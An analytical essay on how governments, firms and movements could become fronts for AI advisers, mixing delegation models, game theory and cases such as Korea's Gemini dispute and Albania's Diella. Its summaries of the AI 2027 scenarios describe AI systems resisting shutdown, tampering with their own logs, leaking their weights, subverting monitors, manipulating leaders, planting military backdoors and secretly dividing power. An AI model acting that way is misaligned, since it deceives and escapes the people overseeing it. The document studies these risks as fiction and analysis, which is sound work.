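# Human factions as fronts for their AI advisers

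## What does it mean for a human faction to become a front for its AI adviser?

A human faction, such as a government, company or political movement, becomes a front for its AI adviser when its leaders keep the recognised right to decide but the adviser in effect makes the decisions. Such groups increasingly use AI systems to plan strategy and negotiate. Few people have written about this exact possibility, but AI safety researchers have outlined futures that include it, and historians and courts have long dealt with the human version, in which one person holds an office and someone else makes its decisions.

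Suppose the prime minister of a mid-sized country signs a treaty with a larger neighbour on river water and electricity. An AI system drafted the text, negotiated the terms over eleven days, mostly with the neighbour's own AI system, and then sent her four pages recommending that she sign. She read them, asked two questions, found the answers sensible and signed. Parliament debates the treaty as hers, and voters will punish her if it goes badly. But if the system had settled on quite different terms and recommended them just as persuasively, she would have signed those instead.

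Her government is a *faction*, an organised human group that acts as one party in a contest. Firms and movements can also be factions. The AI system is the faction's *adviser*, here meaning any AI system that plans, recommends or negotiates for a faction, whatever its official status. The prime minister had *formal authority*, the recognised right to make the decision. The adviser had *real authority*, effective control over what is decided. A *front* is a faction whose human leaders keep formal authority while its adviser holds real authority.

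None of this depends on the adviser's aims. An AI system is *misaligned* when its aims differ from those of the people it is supposed to serve. An *AI faction* is an AI system, or a group of copies or allied systems, that pursues its own aims against rival systems. The prime minister's adviser may be neither misaligned nor part of an AI faction, and it may have got her country the best terms available, but she has no good way of knowing whether any of this is true.

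### Four degrees of delegation

Leaders can hand over more or less of a decision. Four degrees are worth telling apart:

1. Execution. The leader settles the plan and the adviser carries it out. The prime minister fixes the terms she wants, and the system drafts the clauses.
2. Choice. The adviser proposes and the leader chooses. It brings her three possible treaties with the costs of each, and she picks one for her own reasons or sends all three back.
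3. Ratification. The adviser proposes and the leader approves, without forming an independent judgment of the proposal. This is the treaty as she actually signed it.
4. Shaping. The adviser also influences what the leader wants. After two years of its daily briefings she cares more about electricity exports than about the farmers downstream, and the treaty serves the preference she now has.

A human faction becomes a front for its AI adviser when its leaders merely ratify the adviser's decisions instead of making their own. The share of recommendations a leader accepts does not settle whether this has happened, because a prime minister who accepts 98 out of 100 is still choosing if she would have caught a bad one. The line between ratifying and choosing is blurry. An adviser that presents three options out of fifty has already made much of the decision, and a leader who could not have named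 a fourth is close to ratifying. A government can also be a front on one subject, such as trade, and make its own decisions on everything else.

A faction has *independent human agency* if its decisions would change when its leaders' own considered aims changed. Under ratification, a faithful adviser can preserve this agency even if the leader signs whatever arrives. If she changes her mind about the farmers, the adviser takes note and drafts the next treaty differently. This lasts only as long as the adviser keeps acting on her aims. Shaping puts her faction's independent agency in doubt, because once the adviser is shaping her aims as well, it becomes hard to say which of them are her own.

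*Leading Across the Spectrum of Human-AI Relationships* (2026), a paper on management, uses the label "Minotaur" for something close to ratification, in which AI drives the operative logic while people supervise, handle exceptions and keep a formal override. One example is an executive committee that relies on an AI system to set the logic of capital allocation and intervenes mainly in exceptional cases. Leaders in that position may believe their oversight remains strong. The paper treats the pattern as common, but its example is a type of committee, not a particular firm.

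### How it can happen without a hostile adviser

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes the fullest argument that nobody needs to plot anything. It starts from the claim that states have served human interests partly because they needed humans as taxpayers, as soldiers and police who might refuse an order, and as officials who applied the law with some discretion. Citizens have less influence over a state that needs them less. The paper's example is the rentier state, which lives on oil revenue or similar income and is under less pressure to listen to people it hardly taxes. AI could reduce the need for humans much further by producing the taxable wealth, staffing the security services, and drafting and interpreting the law.

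Governments have reasons to let this happen. A state that keeps people in charge of defence or economic planning may fall behind one that gives more power to AI. Automated administration is quick and consistent. AI officials, if the state can control them, do not take bribes or build rival power bases. In their discussion of the economy, Kulveit and colleagues also describe a loop in which people expect machines to take over a kind of work and so stop investing in the human skill, which makes the takeover more likely and more necessary. The same could happen to a foreign ministry that stops training negotiators.

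In the milder of the outcomes that Kulveit and colleagues describe, elections and parliaments continue. Politicians ostensibly make the decisions, but they turn to AI systems to learn what legislation to pass, how to write it, and even what the existing law is. Humans are sovereign in name, but in practice "the high-level decisions are disconnected from citizens and even politicians". Oversight boards may survive too, but they may need more AI to review an AI system's reasoning. Kulveit and colleagues argue that all this can happen without any "deliberate scheme or power-grab by AI systems", even while each system follows its own instructions.

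That picture mixes two different losses. Citizens lose control of the state, and leaders lose control of decisions. The oil states are decent evidence only for the first, since their rulers really have escaped some of the pressure that taxpayers exert. Oil provides revenue but no advice, so a monarch who lives on it still decides as much as he ever did, perhaps more. A front in the sense used here involves the second loss, which the paper supports with an argument about complexity and competition but no historical case. The argument is plausible, but it concerns a future that the paper presents as possible, and the incentives could turn out weaker than it supposes if leaders value their own power enough to slow down.

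### What hangs on the answer

Some people expect several powerful AI systems rather than one, and find this reassuring. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a scenario from the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group that publishes detailed stories about where AI may lead, describes the reasoning. If more companies are at the frontier, their systems will be more varied, so at least one is more likely to be aligned. If people then work out which one it is, the contest becomes "aligned AIs plus humans vs. misaligned AIs". Some also hope that rival AI systems would need human help and have to compete for it, so a government could do well as a *swing ally*, a party whose choice of side can determine which of two rivals wins.

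Both hopes assume human parties that can choose a side. If two AI factions compete while ten governments look on, and each government is a front for one of the factions, the contest has two parties, not the twelve it seems to have. The factions then don't bid for the governments' support, because no government is free to choose between them.

Proposals for governments to slow AI down depend on the same assumption. In *AI 2040*, which the AI Futures Project released in July 2026 and calls a recommendation, not a prediction, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence (AI far beyond the best humans) by about ten years. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the plan calls for a verified slowdown agreed between the United States and China and for development spread over more companies and countries. Leaders who merely sign what an adviser puts in front of them could sign that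 agreement too, but the adviser would decide whether they did.

### The advisers' treaty in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is the most widely noticed story of leaders in this position. Axios reported that US Vice President JD Vance had read it. It has two endings, and leaders become fronts in the one where the race between the United States and China continues.

In the AI 2027 scenario, an invented American company called OpenBrain builds a misaligned system named Agent-5. Within a few months, most senior officials in the US government trust Agent-5 as an adviser. Almost everyone with access talks to it for hours a day, and losing it would feel like losing a laptop and a best friend at once. It gains influence by adjusting its advice and by brokering favours between politicians. By mid-2028 it still needs permission for high-level decisions, but the authorities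 almost always accept its recommendations. Other AI models still nominally monitor it, but it has subverted the monitoring.

In a scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues, the United States and China sign a treaty in 2029 to end an arms build-up that their AI systems had encouraged. The systems propose the treaty's central term, under which a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1, will replace them both and is supposed to look after Americans and Chinese alike. But the two systems are misaligned, Consensus-1 inherits their aims, and the treaty is a bargain between the systems. Presidents and managers keep up what the scenario calls a charade of doing their jobs.

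In the other ending, OpenBrain detects that Agent-5's predecessor, Agent-4, is misaligned and shuts it down. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and the lead author, later admitted it was a flaw that Agent-4 "just rolls over and dies". The 2026 scenario continues the story from that point.

### When rival systems compete for governments

It was written through the alignment research programme MATS, with Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland closely involved. The two main changes are that OpenBrain now has two American competitors only a month behind and that Agent-4 resists.

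In September 2027 Agent-4 expects OpenBrain to discover its aims. It handles much of the company's security, so it lets Chinese hackers steal its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. At DeepCent, the leading Chinese company, a system named Deep-1 is already in charge in practice. It handles security, writes the training code and decides which experiments to run, while the staff monitor it and believe they are in charge. Deep-1 is misaligned too. It gets around the monitoring, talks to Agent-4 and agrees to a kind of merger, and the improved system becomes Deep-2.

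The US president orders Agent-4 and Elara-3, the system of a rival company, Elaris Labs, to test each other for misalignment. Elara-3 is honest, but Agent-4 has tampered with its own logs, so the results are ambiguous. The president has Agent-4 shut down anyway. Chinese researchers then use Deep-1 to help them interpret the published findings, and it steers them towards doubt. Most come to suspect that Agent-4 is, if anything, the better aligned of the two. Chinese leaders, who already believe that Washington wants dominance, like this reading. DeepCent nonetheless freezes its copies of Agent-4 as a precaution, so the humans there can still make a significant decision.

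By November, Deep-2 has great influence in the Chinese Communist Party and can expect to command substantial military resources when it needs them. The story does not explain how a company's research system gained that influence in a ruling party, though that step matters most to the question of fronts.

Agent-4 tries to do the same elsewhere. It spreads its weights across the internet and contacts political leaders in several dozen countries. It tells them that the United States shut it down because it refused to serve American dominance. It adds that they only need to trust it more than they trust the United States, and that they can shut it down whenever they like. It also tells some leaders that they could gain personally. The United States responds with sanctions for any host of Agent-4 and offers to share 15 per cent of American AI computing power among countries that accept inspections.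 Over a dozen governments, including those of Russia, Iran, Brazil, India and Pakistan, reject the offer and begin to use Agent-4 cautiously for low-stakes tasks.

These governments choose a side, and their reasons for fearing dependence on the United States are not foolish, but they lose the ability to choose again. Agent-4 secretly helps criminal groups, and some governments then bring Agent-4 into policing and cyberdefence to deal with the crime. As tension rises, many put it in charge of targeting for drones and missiles. Where governments refuse, it plants backdoors in any military software it can reach.

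On 4 December an Iranian drone swarm hits an Elaris data centre in the United Arab Emirates. American leaders are inclined to ignore the threats and press on, but Elara-3 persuades them to seek a deal. Agent-4 and Deep-2 contact Elara-3 directly, and the three systems agree to divide the universe beyond Earth, with half going to Deep-2, a quarter to Agent-4, and a quarter to Elara-3 to manage on behalf of the United States and its allies. A public arms-control treaty conceals this agreement, and a new Consensus-1 is to enforce both. Elara-3 reports the entire discussion to the White House, which decides that it has no better option. Agent-4 and Deep-2 tell their governments only about the treaty, and everyone signs. Some decades later the Chinese leadership falls from power and realises too late that its adviser had betrayed it.

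In this story, Beijing is plainly a front, but Washington is harder to classify. Its adviser, Elara-3, is honest and tells it everything, yet Elara-3 also changed Washington's mind about negotiating and struck the bargain before reporting it. Whether the White House chose the deal or merely ratified it depends on whether anyone there could have judged the terms without Elara-3's help.

All of this is fiction, written to work out how one set of assumptions might unfold. The outcome depends mostly on two of them. The first is that AI systems become very good at persuasion. The author lists a larger role for persuasion and manipulation among the departures from *AI 2027*, and Agent-4 counts on access to "hundreds of powerful and easily-manipulated humans". If the AIs were less persuasive, the host governments might have given them only low-stakes tasks. The second is that two of the leading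 systems hold stable aims opposed to those of their makers, hide them, and can resist retraining. Without such hidden aims, governments could still become fronts, but the AIs would not secretly divide the spoils.

Kokotajlo, one of the people behind the story, finds its run of upheavals followed by a grand treaty a bit too fast and a bit too optimistic, though he takes it seriously because similar things happen in the group's tabletop exercises. The author followed the branch in which the deal holds largely because it was easier to model. The bargaining also has a gap, since Agent-4 and Deep-2 have to convince Elara-3 that they have terrible weapons while hiding them from everyone else. When the group published *AI 2027*, it considered 2027 the most likely single year for superhuman AI, but 2027 was never the author's median forecast. Kokotajlo (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, moved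 his median from late 2029 to mid-2028 for the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

One step in the plot requires very little of this setup. Elara-3 reports all of a negotiation and Deep-2 reports only half of one, but the two reports look alike to the leader. Any leader, including the prime minister with her four pages, has this problem if she hears about the talks only from the adviser that conducted them.

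## How much planning and negotiation has been handed to AI, and why do leaders hand it over?

Leaders have handed AI systems a great deal of drafting and research, some bargaining over routine contracts and, in war, much of the work of finding targets. Nothing made public in 2025 or 2026 shows a government or large company letting an AI system set its overall strategy. Most known cases are execution or choice, two of the four degrees of delegation. American targeting in the war against Iran probably comes closest to a third, ratification. Even a grand title, such as that of Albania's AI minister, is weak evidence that an AI system makes the decisions.

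### South Korea's Gemini dispute

For several days in October 2026, South Korean politicians used answers from the same chatbot to argue about who may sit in Cabinet meetings. The country had just launched a Serious Crimes Investigation Agency and a new prosecution service, and President Lee Jae Myung wanted their heads to attend. By custom, the chiefs of investigative bodies stay away because they may one day have to investigate the president or his ministers. The new agency's first chief, Kim Ji-yong, attended anyway on 20 October, and the opposition objected that this compromised his neutrality.

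The next day Lee published a post on X headed "I asked Gemini", referring to Google's AI assistant. According to *President uses Gemini to defend plans to invite prosecution chiefs* (Son, 2026), the post dismissed calls to exclude the two chiefs as "a sophistry that directly denies the president's administrative oversight authority". It cited the Constitution and the Government Organization Act, under which the president supervises the heads of central agencies and those heads may attend Cabinet to discuss their own business. Lee added that excluding the chiefs would put investigators and prosecutors beyond democratic control.

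*Why Gemini is at the center of Korean politics* (Yi, 2026) reports that opposition politicians then asked Gemini themselves. Kim Jae-won of the People Power Party asked whether attendance could undermine confidence in the investigators' neutrality, and got a warning that it could. His colleague Yoon Sang-hyun told a parliamentary audit that, according to Gemini, regular attendance was inappropriate. Na Kyung-won, from the same party, shared a similar warning and accused Lee of getting "a biased answer through a biased question". The party's leader, Jang Dong-hyeok, asked whether Lee's own criminal trials, on hold since he took office, should resume, and said Gemini's answer was that of course they should. Lee Jun-seok, a former leader of the smaller Reform Party, wondered why the country didn't just replace the president with Gemini.

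Lee replied on 22 October that he already knew the answer and had cited Gemini to show that his critics had basic facts and logic wrong. His senior secretary for public relations, Sung Ki-hong, said the president "only checked facts on laws with the AI". According to *靑 “대통령, AI에 국정 기대는 것 아냐* (박, 2026), Sung also said that Lee had not discovered the argument through AI, because he had made it publicly in Cabinet on 13 October, eight days before the post.

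Lee had wanted the chiefs to attend since January, so Gemini was probably not the source of the policy. He used it more or less to get legal support for a view he already held, which counts as handing over execution at most. His opponents did the same, and each seems to have got an answer that suited them. When the law and a long custom conflict, the answer depends heavily on how the question is worded, and the politicians chose the wording. A leader who has no opinion yet, asks one question and accepts the reply is in a weaker position.

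American politicians have said less. When reporters on Air Force One asked President Donald Trump in September about his use of AI, he said, "I use AI. Yes, I do." Asked how, he replied, "Well, I don't want to tell you that." *Lee showed how he uses AI. Trump isn't telling* (Han, 2026) also describes two smaller cases. Senator Tommy Tuberville consults ChatGPT on long drives to learn about Medicare and Medicaid, the American public health insurance programmes. Representative Anna Paulina Luna had to defend her staff after text from Anthropic's Claude accidentally appeared in the summary of an amendment to a defence bill.

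Trump's answer could describe almost any use of AI, from polishing jokes to planning a war. Politicians mostly choose which uses of AI the public hears about, and Luna's case became public only because of a slip. The public record therefore probably understates how much AI advice they take and overrepresents the kinds they think will look harmless or modern.

### AI ministers and cabinet advisers

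Albania has gone furthest in giving an AI system a title. Diella began in January 2025 as a chatbot on the government's online services portal. According to *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción* (Pérez, 2026), the state's information agency built it with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI. In September 2025, Prime Minister Edi Rama presented Diella as a minister and promised that public tenders would become "100% incorruptible". DW reported that Rama holds direct responsibility for the virtual minister, so he kept the formal authority.

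For most of the following year, Diella was widely publicized but had little power. In February 2026, *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania* (Shehu, 2026) described it as still technically a chatbot and cited the IT expert Besmir Semanaj, who said no public evidence showed that it had become an autonomous decision-maker. In August, *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (IntelliNews, 2026) still treated evaluating tenders as a future role. By then, prosecutors were investigating senior officials at the agency that built Diella for allegedly rigging tenders, though not the one for Diella itself.

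Earlier in November, Rama still described procurement run entirely by AI as an aim. On the 17th, Diella presented a new system of centralised procurement in a video message (24 ore, *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara*, 2026). Rama also said that month that everything in public procurement now goes through Diella (Abc News, *Revolucion digjital në prokurimet publike, Rama*, 2026). A second virtual assistant, Gjoni, is due to join Diella soon (Kokonozi, *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual*, 2026).

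Diella can handle a tender without picking the winner. *Albania makes history with AI cabinet member*, by the law firm McCarthy Tétrault, describes a design in which the system helps to draft the terms of reference, specify who may bid, set price limits and check the documents. A human procurement expert reviews its recommendations at each stage before they become official. The expert formally makes the choice but may in practice only ratify Diella's recommendations, depending on how closely they check them. The drafting stage matters most because eligibility rules can shut out every bidder but one before anybody compares bids, and an expert who reads a sensible-looking set of rules may not notice which firms they exclude.

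In September 2026 the United Arab Emirates made a quieter move that may matter more, launching a Cabinet AI Adviser. It is meant to make decisions faster and more accurate (Al Amir, 2026, *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils AI Cabinet adviser as new government season begins*) and to speed up the study of projects (TAG 91.1, *UAE Cabinet adopts AI Advisor System to support decision-making*). Later that month the Executive Council of Abu Dhabi, one of the seven emirates, held its first meeting with an agentic AI platform, meaning one whose systems carry out multi-step tasks by themselves. AI tools "shaped discussion on key public programmes" (The National, 2026, *Sheikh Khaled chairs first Abu Dhabi Executive Council meeting*).

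A system that studies projects before ministers discuss them can affect which costs and objections they hear about. Good civil servants ordinarily have this power too, and it may be harmless. An outsider would need to know how often Emirati ministers depart from their system's analysis, and why, to judge how far they are making choices or just ratifying the system's.

Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, announced in October 2025 that an AI system called SKAI would join its board as a voting member. That is more formal authority than the Emirates gave their adviser. But one vote seldom settles a board's decision, so SKAI's influence depends on whether the human directors follow its analysis, which we can't tell from the announcement.

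### Targeting in the Iran war

The Pentagon's Maven Smart System combines data from many sensors and uses computer vision to identify possible targets. In the American and Israeli war against Iran, US Central Command reportedly used it to give senior commanders information in minutes that once took hours or days. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) credits such systems with a large part in the American ability to strike thousands of targets in a short time. Before the war, twenty people using Maven in the army's 18th Airborne Corps had matched the performance of the targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which needed more than 2,000 support staff.

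Twenty people cannot redo the work of two thousand. Suppose they clear 1,000 targets between them in a twelve-hour day. Each target then gets about fourteen minutes of one person's attention, enough to catch an obvious mistake but probably not to build a separate case for or against the strike. These figures are illustrative, and Central Command may have had more staff. Still, having far fewer staff and far more targets pushes officers towards approving the AI's choices instead of making their own, whatever the rules say about human judgment. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) notes that reports of civilian casualties in the Iran strikes strengthened concern about such systems, and that time pressure can make human oversight of them more formal than meaningful.

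Some evidence suggests that commanders have kept more control over AI targeting than early reports implied. Those reports said that Israeli officers in Gaza had only seconds to approve targets suggested by an AI system called Lavender. Kahn and colleagues think this is probably wrong and attribute the results to the levels of confidence that Israeli commanders had chosen to accept. If so, the commanders made one consequential decision in advance, about how much certainty to require, and the system applied it many times. People can reasonably object to the threshold the commanders chose. Selecting targets also doesn't amount to choosing the war or its aims.

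Leaders can also have reasons other than speed to delegate to AI. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, overrode it. An admiral who remembers that case might delegate more out of concern for the lives at stake.

### Suppliers, boards and parties

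The clearest documented case of commercial AI negotiation is several years old and modest. Walmart has too many suppliers for its buyers to negotiate with each one, so it used to give many of the smaller ones standard terms. *How Walmart Automated Supplier Negotiations* (Van Hoek, DeWitt and colleagues, 2022) describes a trial in Canada of a chatbot made by Pactum. The chatbot negotiated with 89 suppliers over terms such as discounts and payment dates, and reached agreement with 64 per cent of them, against a target of 20 per cent. Negotiations took eleven days on average, and Walmart saved 1.5 per cent on the spending concerned.

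Walmart's managers decided beforehand what they wanted and what they would trade for it, so the chatbot was executing their plan, even though it did the haggling. It replaced very little human judgment, because nobody had been negotiating most of these contracts. Much early delegation may be like this, with firms giving AI the decisions they had been making badly or not at all, so that no executive feels any loss of power.

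Evidence on company strategy is much thinner, and the most useful work is theoretical. In *AI as Strategist*, Gans (2025) asks what would happen if an AI system took charge of a firm's strategy. He uses the economist Eric Van den Steen's definition of strategy as "the smallest set of choices to optimally guide other choices". In his model, a firm makes many linked decisions, such as what to make, how to make it and whom to sell it to. Each manager gains from getting their own decision right and from fitting it to the others. The strategist looks into a few of these decisions and announces them, and the rest of the firm adjusts.

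A strategist can get managers to go along by controlling their decisions or by convincing them. Gans assumes that AI is strongest where data is plentiful, which is also where managers are likely to find its analysis credible. An AI strategist therefore needs the least formal authority where its analysis is best, because managers already agree with it. Gans calls the exercise a thought experiment and admits that its picture of AI is a caricature. If he is right, though, a board seat like SKAI's is a weak sign of influence, because an AI system doesn't need a vote when the directors already believe its analysis.

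Political movements have handed less planning and negotiation to AI than some headlines suggest. In September 2025, young protesters in Nepal brought down the government of K. P. Sharma Oli, and thousands of people used the chat platform Discord to debate and vote on whom to back as interim prime minister. Their favourite, the former chief justice Sushila Karki, took office within days, after talks that involved the president and the army. Some participants may well have consulted chatbots, but people cast the votes, and the people who commanded the army had to accept the result.

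In Japan, a small party called Path to Rebirth announced the same month that an AI system would lead it, after poor election results and the departure of its founder. Koki Okumura, a doctoral student, became the human leader and said he would defer to the AI. The party intended the AI to decide matters such as how to divide resources among members, but not to dictate their political activities. If the plan went ahead, Okumura would be openly ratifying the AI's decisions. But the party had no seats in the national parliament, so it had little to lose and could gain a good deal of attention.

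### Why leaders who want control still delegate

None of these leaders said they wanted less power. One reason they might give it up anyway is that rivals leave them little choice, and a simple game shows how.

Two governments, A and B, compete for trade and influence worth 10 points. If both governments' leaders make their own decisions, the governments move equally fast and get 5 points each. If only one government delegates its planning to an AI adviser, it moves faster and gets 8 points, leaving 2 for the other. If both delegate, they are equally fast again and get 5 each. Leaders who delegate also lose 2 points, the value they place on the control they give up. In the table, A's result comes first.

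| | B's leaders decide | B delegates |
|---|---|---|
| **A's leaders decide** | 5, 5 | 2, 6 |
| **A delegates** | 6, 2 | 3, 3 |

If B's leaders keep making the decisions themselves, A does better by delegating, with 6 points instead of 5. If B delegates, A still does better by delegating, with 3 points instead of 2. The same reasoning applies to B, so both delegate and get 3, although both would have preferred the 5 they started with, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. More generally, if *g* is the gain from being the faster side and *k* is the loss from giving up control, each government delegates whenever *g* is larger than *k*. When both delegate, the gains cancel out and each is worse off by *k*.

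A and B could agree to keep their leaders in charge. But this would be harder to verify than the number of missiles each side has, because each would have trouble checking that the other's leaders were really deciding and not just signing.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes the same argument about a whole society. It argues that once AI-run operations set the pace, a firm needs still more AI to keep up, and switching the systems off eventually becomes too expensive. People lose control through "a series of small, apparently sensible decisions", each of which saves some time or money.

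Hendrycks and colleagues argue for this but give no data on firms or ministries that went through it. The argument is strongest where deciding slowly means losing, as in air defence, cyberattacks or some financial markets. It is weaker for a treaty on river water, where the prime minister could have spent another month on her four pages without harm. She might still face competitive pressure indirectly, if her neighbour's government can run forty such negotiations at once and hers can manage three.

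### Sending a tougher negotiator

Leaders can also gain from delegating to an agent no faster or cleverer than they are. Thomas Schelling, in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), argued that a bargainer can become stronger by losing the freedom to give way. One method is to send an agent whose instructions are hard to change, or who has reasons of his own to refuse a compromise. The other side then has to choose between the agent's terms and no deal.

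Chaim Fershtman and Kenneth Judd worked out a version for companies in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly* (1987). For example, two firms might sell the same product at a price of 100 minus their combined output, with each unit costing 40 to make. If both owners run their own firms, each firm produces 20 units and earns 400.

Now one owner hires a manager and rewards him partly for sales instead of only for profit, so that he behaves as if a unit cost 25. He produces 30 units, and the best the rival can do is cut back to 15. The first owner earns 450 and the rival 225, so the first owner has gained by hiring someone who doesn't share the owner's aims. But the rival can hire a manager too. When each owner picks the best incentives given the other's choice, both firms produce 24 units and earn 288 each, well below the 400 each made without managers.

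The direction of the effect depends on the type of contest. Fershtman and Judd found that when firms compete by setting prices instead of quantities, owners prefer managers who are less aggressive than themselves, and both firms can end up better off. So two governments with AI negotiators would not necessarily push each other into harsher bargaining.

In either case the rival has to believe that the agent will act as instructed. A rival that cannot see the manager's incentives, or suspects that the owner will quietly change them, has no reason to cut back. AI negotiators might help with the first problem, since a government could in principle let the other side inspect the system and its instructions. The second problem is harder, because if the prime minister can change the instructions at any moment, her neighbour will hold out until she does. She gets the advantage only if she actually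 gives up the power to overrule her adviser, at least for this negotiation, and her government is then close to being a front for the adviser.

### Lost skills and the example of chess

In the game between A and B, a government could at least go back to making its own decisions, but it scores less by doing so once it has lost the skill. After ten years without training negotiators, a government that stops delegating might get 1 point instead of 2 against a delegating rival.

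Medicine offers some direct evidence that such losses happen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) covers four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths in the bowel. In examinations done without the AI, the share of patients in whom doctors found at least one growth of a certain precancerous type fell from 28.4 per cent before its introduction to 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study was observational, so something else may have caused the fall, and spotting growths is very different from statecraft. But the result suggests that skills can fade within months.

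Chess has the longest record of people and machines deciding together. In 1998 Garry Kasparov, then the world's top-rated player, played a match against Veselin Topalov in which each man could consult a computer. The match ended 3–3, though Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers a few weeks earlier. Kasparov later explained that the machines had cancelled out his advantage in calculation. Both men still chose their own moves and used the computers to check for blunders.

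In 2005 an online chess tournament allowed any combination of people and computers. The entrants included strong grandmasters with computers, but two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won with three ordinary machines. They were good at judging which program to trust in which kind of position and where to make it look deeper. The human contribution was still decisive, but it had already moved from choosing good moves to managing the programs that found them.

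Since then the programs have pulled far ahead. Under chess's Elo rating system, a player rated 400 points below an opponent should expect to score about 9 per cent of the available points, and one rated 700 below should expect under 2 per cent. The best programs are now several hundred points stronger than any human, so a player who overrules one on general instinct is nearly always making a mistake. In correspondence chess, which allows computers and gives players days for each move, almost every game at the highest level is drawn. Good players can still add something through preparation and patience, but rarely enough to beat one another.

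These players stopped overruling the machine because overruling it lost games; nobody had to deceive or pressure them. A minister with an adviser of similar quality would have the same reason to approve its recommendations, and doing so would be sensible rather than inattentive.

Unlike chess players, who all want checkmate, ministers disagree about what to aim for, and no rules settle whether they achieved it. A minister who could never out-plan her adviser might still be a better judge of which towns she is willing to flood. Mistakes also take longer to show in government than in chess. A government may wait twenty years to learn whether a treaty was wise, so leaders could start deferring to their advisers long before the advisers are good enough to justify it, or long after.

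### What holds delegation back

AI systems in late 2026 are weaker at the kind of work strategy requires than chess programs are at chess. In November the research group Epoch AI found that leading models fell short of its staff standard on real work.

In the game, weaker advice means a smaller *g*. If a government gained only 1 point by delegating its planning and its leaders still lost 2, neither side would delegate.

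It is less clear how reassuring this is. Epoch is a research organisation, and research differs from negotiating a treaty. A tired minister at midnight also has to compare the adviser with whatever help she can get at that hour, which may fall well short of Epoch's staff. Models are still improving, so the shortfall may not last.

Leaders' attachment to power is probably the more durable limit on delegation, since it raises *k*. People who have spent thirty years getting into office usually don't want to give up making the decisions. In the Korean dispute, Lee insisted that supervising state affairs was the president's right and duty, and his office quickly denied that he was asking an AI how to govern. His opponents' mockery suggests that voters may also punish a president who seems to take orders from a chatbot.

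But that penalty applies to delegation people can see. In January 2026 Jungherr and colleagues surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries about military AI. Support fell as automation increased, and fully autonomous lethal force was the least popular use in every country. Such polls give a government a reason to have a human sign each decision, but much less reason to make sure that person has time to think about it.

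A leader's love of power also does little to stop the people who work for her from relying on AI. An officer whose superiors count targets, or an aide with nine summaries to write by morning, loses no authority by using it and may finish sooner. In Luna's office, it was the staff who used Claude. A president could refuse to consult an AI adviser and still spend her day choosing among options that AI systems wrote for her staff.

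## How can an adviser with no authority end up deciding?

An adviser with no authority ends up deciding when the leader it advises has good reason not to check its work, or when it controls what she sees when she does check. Economists have modelled both situations with managers, prosecutors and lobbyists in mind. Applying their models to AI is an analogy, but the arithmetic is the same whether the adviser is a person or a machine.

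### Why a good adviser makes checking less worthwhile

The economists Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, describe a boss and a subordinate who each try to find out which of several projects is best. Put the prime minister and her adviser in those roles, with several possible treaties to choose from. One treaty is best for her and one is best by the adviser's standards, and these may be the same treaty. At least one other would be a disaster, so she won't choose blindly. Three numbers describe the situation:

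- *E* is the probability that she works out for herself what each treaty would do. She can raise it by putting in more effort.
- *e* is the probability that the adviser works it out.
- α (alpha) is their *congruence*, the probability that the treaty the adviser prefers is also the one she would prefer if she were fully informed.

If she knows the answer, she picks her own favourite whatever the adviser recommends. If only the adviser knows, she approves its recommendation, because it is probably good for her and she might pick the disastrous option if she guessed. Aghion and Tirole call this rubber-stamping. If neither knows, she approves nothing. The adviser therefore holds real authority only when it knows the answer and she doesn't, which happens with probability (1 − *E*)*e*.

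How hard should she look? Say that her favourite treaty is worth 1 to her and the adviser's favourite, when it differs from hers, is worth 0. Say also that effort costs her *E*²/2, so each extra bit of certainty costs more than the last. Her expected net benefit is then

*E* + (1 − *E*)*e*α − *E*²/2.

The first term covers the cases where she knows, the second covers those where she relies on the adviser, and the third is the cost of looking. Raising *E* slightly replaces the adviser's choice, worth *e*α to her on average, with her own, worth 1. The gain is 1 − *e*α for each unit of *E*, and the cost is *E*. She stops where the two are equal:

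*E* = 1 − *e*α.

With α at 0.9, this gives the following results.

| Adviser's chance of knowing (*e*) | Leader's chance of knowing (*E*) | Adviser's share of decisions made | Leader's net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0% | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 29% | 0.60 |
| 0.9 | 0.19 | 79% | 0.83 |
| 0.99 | 0.11 | 89% | 0.90 |

In the second row, for example, the leader decides in 55 per cent of cases and the adviser in 22.5 per cent (0.45 × 0.5). Nobody knows enough to act in the rest. The adviser therefore makes 29 per cent of the decisions (22.5 out of 77.5).

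As the adviser improves, the leader looks into questions herself less and the adviser ends up making most of her decisions, yet she is better off at every step. A rational leader has a reason to stop looking, because working as hard with an excellent adviser as with a mediocre one would waste her time.

A busy leader can lose as much control to a much weaker adviser. If she oversees five subjects and the cost of effort depends on her total across them, *E* for each subject falls to a fifth of what it was. With an adviser that knows the answer only half the time, *E* falls from 0.55 to 0.11, and the adviser's share of decisions rises from 29 to 80 per cent.

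Urgency has a similar effect. Suppose she has a 5 per cent chance each day of working out which treaty is best, and α is still 0.9. Each day she delays, she loses 0.9 of a day's benefit, but she has that 5 per cent chance of gaining an extra 0.1 for every day the treaty still has to run. Ignoring interest, she should sign at once if the treaty will last less than about 180 days, but should look for the best one first if it is a river treaty meant to last twenty years.

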